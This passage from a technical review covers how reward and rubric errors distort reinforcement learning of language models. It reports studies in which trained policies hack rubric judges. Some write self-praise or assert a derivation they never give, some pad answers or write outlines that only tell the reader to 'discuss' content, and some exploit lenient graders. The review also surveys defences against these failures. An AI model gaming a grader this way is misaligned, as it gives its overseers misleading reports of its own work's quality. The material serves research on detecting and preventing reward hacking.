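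Shang and colleagues used the classes to adjust accuracy so that a ranking error doesn't count if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. They trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

### False positives and false negatives

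These classes suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Both harmful errors score a bad answer too high, while scoring a good answer too low usually does little damage if other good answers still score well. But Shang and colleagues don't directly compare false positives with false negatives, and the other evidence is mixed.

Exact matching offers some support for the view that false negatives do less harm than false positives. Its errors are nearly all false negatives, yet it worked almost as well as a judge in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues. Zhang, Li and colleagues found mixed results. Judges that decided before explaining gave more undeserved credit than those that explained first, but usually trained better policies. The weaker judge also gave more undeserved credit when it graded all the criteria at once, and this produced worse policies in five of eight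 comparisons. Neither change affected only false positives, so these comparisons don't isolate their effect.

In a GRPO group, the damage from a wrong verdict depends on how many answers are good. The table shows the effect of one wrong verdict on eight answers, each scored 0 or 1.

| Good answers in the group | One false positive | One false negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | The bad answer gets +1.73, as much as the good one | All score 0, and the policy learns nothing |
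| 7 of 8 | All score 1, and the policy learns nothing | The good answer gets −1.73, as much as the bad one |

When good answers are rare, a false positive teaches the policy something wrong, while a false negative only wastes the group of sampled answers. Once most answers are good, the two errors swap effects.

Giving undeserved credit and withholding deserved credit still have different effects if the judge makes the same error consistently. When the judge gives an answer undeserved credit, the model learns to produce it more often, so the judge repeats the error more often. The next section covers this problem. Withholding credit from a good answer makes the model produce it less often, which does little harm if there are other good answers, unless a whole approach disappears, such as the garden-hose explanation.

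### Errors among the best answers

Training concentrates the policy on high-scoring answers, so errors among those answers should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive this from a standard result. If training maximises the reward *r* minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original policy π₀, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r/β)

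They measure quality by rank among the original policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume that the proxy reward only rearranges these ranks. The average quality after training is then

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

where q(u) is the true quality of the answer that the proxy ranks at *u*. The weight e^(u/β) rises steeply. With β = 0.1, an answer at the top of the ranking counts about 22,000 times as much as one at the bottom. The formula gives these results:

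| Proxy reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0.90 |
| Worse half of the answers in reverse order | 75% | 0.90 |
| Better half of the answers in reverse order | 75% | 0.60 |

The last two rewards have the same accuracy, but one is almost as good as a perfect reward, while the other loses three quarters of the improvement over the original average of 0.50. Errors at the top also lower quality more as training moves further from the original policy. Reversing only the best tenth lowers quality from 0.90 to 0.89 with β = 0.1, but from 0.99 to 0.91 with β = 0.01.

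The derivation assumes that answers of equal quality get equal scores. Real judges often violate this assumption, for example by preferring longer answers, and the formula doesn't cover such errors. The formula also describes the end point of training, not how long the policy takes to reach it.

To test the idea, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics, then refine them by comparing pairs of answers and adding criteria that distinguished the two. In one medical case, the new criterion required the answer to call for urgent imaging. The pairs came from a weaker model, a stronger one or a varied set of strong models. The table shows how often each kind of rubric picked the answer GPT-4.1 preferred, on strong and on weak pairs. It also shows the results of training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GRPO, including its win rate against a stronger version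 of the same model.

| Rubric | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from the weaker model | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from the stronger model | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four strong pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
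| Refined with four strong, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Accuracy on strong pairs is below 50% because ties count as errors. The second and third rows give the clearest evidence, since both rubrics had one round of refinement. Refining with the stronger pair improved accuracy on strong answers and slightly reduced it on weak ones, and the resulting policy did better on both tests. The last row fits this pattern less well, because the best policy came from a rubric that was slightly less accurate on strong pairs than the one before it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which may inflate the results for the refined rubrics. HealthBench is more independent because physicians wrote its criteria, and policies trained with the rubrics refined on strong answers also score higher there.

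## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against a cheap reward?

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and training makes both kinds more likely. Suppose half of a policy's answers to the blood-pressure prompt are poor and nearly all the rest are good. One answer in a thousand is a trick answer, which assures the patient that it has explained everything clearly but explains nothing. Quality and score are both 0.2 for poor answers and both 0.8 for good ones. Trick answers have a quality of 0.1, but the judge gives them a score of 1. The table uses the previous section's formula for the best possible policy, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

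| Penalty β | Share of trick answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.05 | 9.9% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 97.8% | 1.00 | 0.12 |

At first, trick answers are too rare to matter, so score and quality rise together. When the penalty is weak enough, the model gives mostly trick answers because they score highest.

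In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised policies against learned reward models. As a policy moved further from the starting model, true reward rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call the decline over-optimisation.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same curve with rubrics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token, also graded the policy's answers to held-out prompts. On the hard part of HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. GPT-4o-mini is clearly the more lenient grader, but a constant difference in leniency can't explain why one score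 fell while the other rose.

### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference graders and had no influence on training.

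The training judges were chosen by comparing several candidates' verdicts on the untrained policy's answers with the reference graders' majority verdict. False positives are given as a share of all verdicts.

| Candidate judge | Agreement, medicine | False positives, medicine | Agreement, science | False positives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
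| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 84.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

In about a third of its verdicts, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit that the reference graders rejected. In the RuscaRL experiments, a version of this model agreed with medical experts nearly as well as larger judges did. The difference may be because it graded one criterion per call there, while each judge here graded the whole rubric in a single call.

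Mahmoud and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, and trained a policy with each in both fields. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the reference graders marked the policy's answers to the same 300 test questions. The main measure is the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

The sums cover every criterion of every test question, and *w* is the criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if all three reference graders reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an explanation newly earns credit for saying that the reading is high (weight 1.0), advising a repeat measurement (0.7) and using plain words (0.3). If the advice is the only one of these that all three graders reject, the rate is 0.7 / 2.0 = 35%.

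With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the reference graders gave these policies better marks.

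The 65% rate is the share of new credit that is undeserved, not the share of the policy's total credit. It can rise simply because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make. It also started at 39%, so the weak judge was making many of these mistakes from the beginning. However, requiring all three graders to reject a criterion makes the estimate conservative.

HealthBench provides a separate test of the medical policies, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' rubrics to answers to 1,000 prompts.

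| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost 1.5 of the 7.8 points it had gained. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a loss of 25% of the gain, but by their own figures it is 19%. The policy was still much better than before training. Each setting had only one run, so part of the decline may be due to chance, but the reference graders' marks rose and fell in a similar way.

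It is less clear how far to trust the reference graders. On a separate set of answers that medical experts had labeled pass or fail, they scored 79.7 to 80.9 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about the same at 80.2, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3. But older GPT-4 models had written those answers without any training against these judges, so the test doesn't measure how well the graders handle answers from a policy that has learned to exploit a judge.

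### Credit for missing content

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 cases of undeserved credit into three types. The examples in the table apply them to the blood-pressure rubric.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Text that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of the criterion | 36.0% | Says what each figure measures | An explanation of the upper figure only |
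| The judge infers something the answer never states | 34.6% | Advises a repeat measurement | "Keep your blood pressure in mind." |
| The answer covers something related but not the exact point | 29.4% | Says that the reading is higher than normal | "Blood pressure can be too high or too low." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria, as recursive rubric decomposition does, should reduce the first type, but it wouldn't help when the judge infers content that isn't there.

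A policy can also earn credit by claiming that its answer is good. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added this kind of weakness to a reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary judge scored each answer, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

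The number of training steps before the policy began exploiting the bonus varied widely. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began around step 116 when the bonus was for particular words, 301 for a particular format, and 478 for self-praise. It began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in successful answers, so ordinary training made it more common. In two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the bonus during the run. A short training run without signs of reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

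Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found the same behaviour without planting a weakness. They first trained their policy to imitate answers to science questions that a larger model had written to maximise the rubric score. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. When asked to derive a physics formula, the trained policy wrote that it had presented the derivation and that the answer was "at least 7000 words long". It supplied no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. After 600 steps, a search for phrases of this kind flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers.

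Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to give no credit for mere claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion about content. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.422. A program then removed credit when the quoted text did not appear in the answer or was only a heading, which lowered the score to 0.404. Most of the drop therefore came from the new instructions, which any developer can adopt, although grading takes longer because the judge must write out the quotations.

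This is good evidence that requiring quotations exposes empty claims after training. Wang, Shi and colleagues didn't use the stricter grading as a training reward, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit it, for example by including one quotable sentence for each criterion, whether or not the sentence was true.

The first stage of training made a large difference. In the other version of the experiment, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the next-token probabilities of a larger model that could see the rubric. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that imitating complete answers had taught the first policy to make such claims, which the judge then rewarded.

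Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't prevent reward hacking. In a separate run, the larger model's only instruction was to write a complete answer using the rubric. The policy that imitated it learned to write outlines telling the reader to "discuss" or "provide" the required content. Regrading lowered that policy's score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### More complete but worse answers

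Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the untrained medical policy with the one trained with the strong judge. The three reference graders preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the graders' average marks without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

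| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and contained more false claims. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a heading, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what should appear in an answer is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

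In the comparison without rubrics, the instructions told graders to count false claims, mark down padding, and prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. These priorities are reasonable for medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller preference for the untrained policy. On HealthBench prompts, where training lengthened answers less, the overall mark fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

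*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger decline with physicians' criteria. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with a weighted-sum reward, then scored its answers with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training raised coverage, the score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual conversations, from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered appropriateness, the score on its physician-consensus criteria, from 54.1 to 26.0. The physician-consensus criteria cover whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care.

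One test message was "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's reply was about 10,900 characters long and failed both physician criteria, one of which required it not to bury the advice to see a doctor.

The decline isn't inevitable. Motwani and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on health questions, and its score improved on what appears to be the same set of consensus criteria, even though they used a separate rubric for each conversation. The two experiments used different training rubrics and judges, so it isn't clear which difference explains the different outcomes.

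Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained medical policy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 65.7% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. For science questions, they chose the untrained policy in 1.2% and 90.3% of comparisons, respectively. They disagree so much that at least one must be a poor guide to quality in science, so removing the rubric doesn't make a judge reliable. For creative writing, both strongly preferred the trained policy.

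### Grouping the criteria

According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the weighted sum causes much of the damage because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. The study tested this by editing answers the model gave to 300 medical cases before training. Mentioning another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, which is within the variation caused by rewording an answer.

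The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The table applies this to the five blood-pressure criteria. The first group, with a weight of 2.6, covers what the reading means. The answer must call the reading high, avoid calling it an emergency, and explain both figures. The second group, with a weight of 1.0, covers what to do next. The answer must advise measuring again and use plain words.

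| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but full of medical terms | 0.92 | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 |
| Correct and plain, but with no advice | 0.81 | 2.6 / 3.6 = 0.72 |
| Calm and plain, explains both figures, but calls the reading normal | 0.53 | 0 |

Grouping removes the undeserved credit for the false answer, but it also gives the first two answers the same score. Each group in ProRubric also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. A model creates the groups once before training, and the judge gives one verdict per group.

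The table shows the medical results, averaged over three training runs with each reward. All the trained policies learned by reinforcement learning.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
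| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, without losing coverage. Just halving the length limit recovered about one point, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. With ProRubric, appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's, and answers were about three times as long. An answer can still make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

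Most developers could get the same benefit without ProRubric. In medicine, giving one score for the whole rubric worked equally well, and it doesn't require anyone to form groups. Gunjal and colleagues had already tested this method, called implicit aggregation. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, less than the variation between runs. ProRubric's advantage was clearer in science, where it recovered 7.5 points and the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2.

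Imitation did even better in medicine. When the same model learned to imitate existing answers to the medical prompts, without reinforcement learning, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Its HealthBench score was 35.1, compared with 34.7 for ProRubric. But imitation lowered the model's score on medical exam questions from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric left it almost unchanged. Developers who have good example answers should at least compare the two approaches.

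### Changing the rubric

Rubric Dropout, Yang, Guo and colleagues' method, randomly removes some of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only when that criterion is present. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO compares them fairly. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

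The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on the medical and science tests. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600. The dropout runs removed about half of the criteria.

| Test and policy size | Peak without dropout | Late without dropout | Late with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
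| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better policy than late training with dropout. The medical gains are also uncertain because every setting had only one run except the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, whose second dropout run scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing. Removing about 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered everything that matters.

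Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward nearly the same thing. If three criteria reward a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which improved late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain is relative to the 4-billion-parameter medical run that scored 23.1. The other ordinary dropout run scored 26.2, higher than both block-removal runs, which scored 25.9 and 25.1.

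Another approach is to look for weaknesses in the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a judge gives the answer full marks and another model confirms that it has a serious defect, a fourth model revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other criteria still work. This process runs for up to seven rounds per prompt. For the blood-pressure prompt, the first model might write an explanation that meets all five criteria but tells the patient to double their medication, and the revised rubric would then forbid such advice.

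Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. A judge using RubricArmor's rubrics preferred the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the method in *Chasing the Tail*. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 72.8% when the model wrote test answers without trying to exploit the rubric, so the attempts to exploit it seem to help.

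This is indirect evidence, because the answers in these pairs didn't come from a policy trained against the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also report a more relevant result, that RubricArmor gave the best training results in 13 of 15 comparisons. But a policy makes far more attempts than the attacking model, so it may still find weaknesses in a rubric that the attacking model missed.

### When to stop training

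If true quality rises and then falls, developers can avoid much of the damage by stopping training near the peak. The training reward doesn't reveal the peak, since it keeps rising. Developers can find it with reference graders, but Mahmoud and colleagues needed three frontier models to check every criterion. They propose a signal that takes less compute, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities.

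The policy first writes ten answers to each of 300 test prompts with the rubric in view. The system then calculates how probable the policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. The answers written with the rubric are a good target. In medicine, the reference graders gave the untrained model's answers an average of 0.75 when it saw the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't.

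The gap stopped improving midway through training with the weak judge, but improved until near the end with the strong judge. In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference graders' marks at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap and the marks peaked within 100 steps of each other.

The gap is a useful warning, but using it to decide when to stop training gained little here. With the weak judge and medical policies of three sizes, stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81% in the reference graders' score, while stopping at the best gap lost at most 0.13%. Stopping early would help more when quality falls steeply, as it did in the science runs of Yang, Guo and colleagues, but nobody has tested the gap there.

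Stopping training at the peak also works poorly if the damage comes early. In a repeat of the weighted-sum medical training from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at that point but fell to 35.3 by the end. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved appropriateness, but only by preventing the policy from learning much.

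The gap can't reveal a bad rubric either, because it only measures how well the policy has learned to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until near the end of training, yet the reference graders preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's when they compared them without a rubric.

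## How should a small budget of expensive judgement be spent?

Suppose doctors have time for 1,000 judgements of health answers such as the blood-pressure explanation. At two minutes each, these would take about 33 hours and cover less than 1% of the 128,000 answers in the training run costed earlier. The 2016 proposal of semi-supervised reinforcement learning left open how best to use so few judgements. Developers could train a small judge on them, save them for the prompts where the cheap reward does the most damage, or use them to correct an average of cheap scores. They could also replace some of them with a larger number of rougher judgements.

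### Training a small judge

Developers can train a small judge to reproduce a larger one's verdicts (distillation). *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) did this for claim verification. Its policy receives a claim and a document, breaks the claim into questions, answers each from the document, and decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. In the standard version, Qwen3-32B judges the questions and answers. When it rated questions for relevance, it gave almost all of them about 0.9, including ones that led to a wrong verdict. The judge therefore makes narrower decisions, such as whether the document can answer a question. To test whether a question is necessary, the system removes its answer and checks whether the judge's verdict on the claim changes.

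Narrow decisions like these suit small models. Roy Dipta and colleagues replaced the judge with eight classifiers of about 400 million parameters each, which share a base model and differ only in small sets of added weights. They trained each classifier on between 1,200 and 250,000 of the large judge's earlier verdicts, then kept it fixed while the policy trained. The table shows accuracy on nine datasets related to the training data and on two unrelated ones, CoverBench and LLM-AggreFact.

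| Judge used in training | GPU-hours | Related datasets | CoverBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model, reasoning before its verdict) | 0 | 83.3 | 59.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 240 | 86.3 | 62.5 | 77.0 |
| Eight small classifiers | 48 | 85.8 | 61.0 | 76.4 |

Training the classifiers took another 24 GPU-hours, a one-time expense of computing time. Ten runs would take 504 GPU-hours with the small classifiers and 2,400 with the large judge. These totals exclude the computing time for the large judge's original verdicts, which the developers already had from earlier work.

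Roy Dipta and colleagues say that the small classifiers keep about 99% of the accuracy on the related datasets, but the untrained model already had most of that accuracy. On the related datasets, the classifiers lost about a sixth of the gain from training, and on CoverBench they lost half, although differences this small may be partly due to chance.

Claim verification also has labels, and code compares the policy's final verdict with the labelled one. A policy that fooled the classifiers would therefore still lose reward for a wrong verdict. A blood-pressure explanation has no such check, so a fixed small judge would be easier to exploit there.

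With 1,000 judgements, doctors could supply nearly as many examples as the smallest of these classifiers needed, and could mark all five blood-pressure criteria in one reading. For criteria that need far more examples, the doctors would do better to check a large judge's verdicts and let that judge label the rest. The small judge would then copy any errors they missed.

### Choosing what to label

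Some labels change training much more than others. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this on maths problems in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. In their setup, developers can buy the correct answers to some problems and use the majority-vote reward described earlier for the rest.

If the vote is right, the correct answer changes nothing. If it is wrong, the benefit depends on the other answers in the group. Wang and colleagues measure it with the corrective advantage gap:

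gap = √[(A₁ − Ã₁)² + … + (A_G − Ã_G)²]

where A₁ to A_G are the advantages that the *G* answers would get with the correct answer, and Ã₁ to Ã_G are those they get from the vote. The gap for a group of eight can be worked out as follows:

| The eight answers | Gap |
|---|---|
| The majority is right | 0 |
| Five agree on a wrong answer, and none of the others is right | 2.83 |
| Five agree on a wrong answer, and one of the others is right | 4.88 |
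| Five agree on a wrong answer, and the other three are right | 5.66 |

In the second row, buying the label stops the policy from learning the wrong answer but gives it nothing better to learn. In the last row, buying the label reverses every advantage. Wang and colleagues prove that a larger gap lowers the maximum possible alignment between the vote's update and the correct update. In the simplest case, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 − gap²/(2G). For a gap of 5.66, the cosine is −1, so the vote pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction.

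Developers can't calculate the gap without the correct answer, so they have to predict the gap before deciding which labels to buy. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers that both take as input the policy's internal states, the lengths of its answers and how the answers split between different results.

1. The first classifier estimates the probability that the vote is right. CARE keeps the vote for the 10% to 25% of problems where this is highest, and multiplies their advantages by the estimated probability.
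2. For each remaining problem, the second classifier predicts how many of the minority answers are correct, which gives an expected gap. CARE buys labels for the problems with the largest expected gaps, up to the budget.
3. CARE drops all the other problems from that update.
4. The new labels train both classifiers further before the next round.

The table shows average scores on six sets of maths problems for three sizes of Qwen model. The budget was 20% of the problems in each round.

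| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| None, votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| The 20% with the largest true gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems was no better than labelling none. CARE outperformed selection by the true gap, which developers could never use in practice, probably because CARE drops doubtful problems while that method still trains on their votes. In a further test, every other way of choosing which problems to label also worked better when training used only the labelled problems. Developers with few labels should therefore consider leaving out prompts whose cheap reward they don't trust.

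Results for other budgets are available only for the smallest model. With 40% of the labels, CARE matched training on all of them, and with 80% it did slightly better. On logic puzzles, the same model scored 21.0 with CARE using 20% of the labels, 20.9 with all the labels and 3.6 with votes alone. Training with CARE took about 8% longer than with random selection.

Labels for randomly chosen claims were more useful in claim verification. Roy Dipta and colleagues used known verdicts for only 10% of the claims and majority votes for the rest. Accuracy on the related datasets was 84.6, compared with 86.3 when every claim had a known verdict. Most of their other rewards don't depend on the known verdict, so a wrong vote does less damage. More labels didn't always help, though. In single runs, accuracy on CoverBench was 60.6 with 10% of the labels and 54.3 with 50%.

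Grading health advice would take far more expert time than grading maths. One correct answer to a maths problem can be used to mark all eight attempts, and reused whenever the problem returns. A doctor would have to grade all eight explanations, which takes 16 minutes. CARE's 20% budget covered about 3,480 problems in each pass through the data, so the same budget would need more than 900 hours of doctors' time per pass. Developers would also need another way to find the prompts worth labelling, because free-text responses have no majority answer. They could choose prompts where two judges rank the responses differently. Wang and colleagues tested only maths and logic.

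### Correcting an average

Developers often need a reliable average more than a verdict on each answer, for example to decide whether the policy is still improving. A control variate is a cheap, correlated measurement that makes such an average more precise. Suppose a judge scores *N* answers, and doctors also score a random *n* of them. The estimate of the doctors' average over all the answers is

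estimate = H̄_n + c · (L̄_N − L̄_n)

Here H̄_n is the doctors' average on their *n* answers, L̄_n is the judge's average on the same answers, L̄_N is the judge's average on all *N*, and *c* is a constant. If the doctors' average is 6.2 and the judge's averages are 7.5 on the shared answers and 7.8 on all of them, the answers the doctors scored were slightly worse than average. With c = 0.8, the estimate rises to 6.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 6.44. The judge's leniency has no effect, because adding two points to all its scores leaves the difference in brackets unchanged.

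To see how much precision this adds, let σ² be the variance of the doctors' scores, τ² that of the judge's scores, and ρ the correlation between them. Because the *n* answers are among the *N*,

variance of H̄_n = σ²/n

variance of (L̄_N − L̄_n) = τ²(1/n − 1/N)

covariance of the two = −ρστ(1/n − 1/N)

The variance of the whole estimate is therefore

σ²/n + (1/n − 1/N)(c²τ² − 2cρστ)

This is smallest when c = ρσ/τ, and then it equals

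σ² · [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

With ρ = 0.8, n = 100 and N = 10,000, the expression in brackets is 0.003664. Without the judge, doctors would need to give 1/0.003664, or about 273, scores for the same precision. At the earlier made-up price of a tenth of a cent per call, $10 of judging saves almost six hours of doctors' time.

The saving depends mostly on the correlation:

| Correlation between judge and doctors | What 100 doctors' scores are worth |
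|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 273 |
| 0.9 | 505 |

Additional cheap scores soon add little. If their correlation with doctors' scores is 0.8, even an unlimited number of them would make 100 doctors' scores only as informative as 278. At that point, money is better spent on a cheap judge that agrees more closely with the doctors than on more scores from the same one.

### Correcting the training update

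An accurate average doesn't show which of the policy's answers are better, but developers can apply the same correction to the policy update. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) did this for robots in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*. "Multi-fidelity" means combining accurate data that is hard to collect with rough data that is easy to collect. The accurate data came from a real robot or a detailed simulation, and the rough data came from a simpler simulation.

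For each expensive attempt, their method runs a matching cheap one with the same starting state and the same random choices. It calculates each attempt's contribution to the training objective, then uses the cheap contributions to correct the expensive ones, as in the formula above. In their hardest simulated task, a humanoid walking on rough ground, the method with the smallest budget of expensive data matched ordinary training with 16 times as much. It beat training on the expensive data alone in 14 of 16 combinations of task and budget, and was never clearly worse. Methods that trained directly on the cheap data gained more on the easy tasks but were unreliable on the hard ones.

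They also trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube, with four real attempts per update. Its success rate rose from 40% to 91.7%, compared with 55% when the updates used only the real attempts. Each figure comes from three training runs of 320 attempts.

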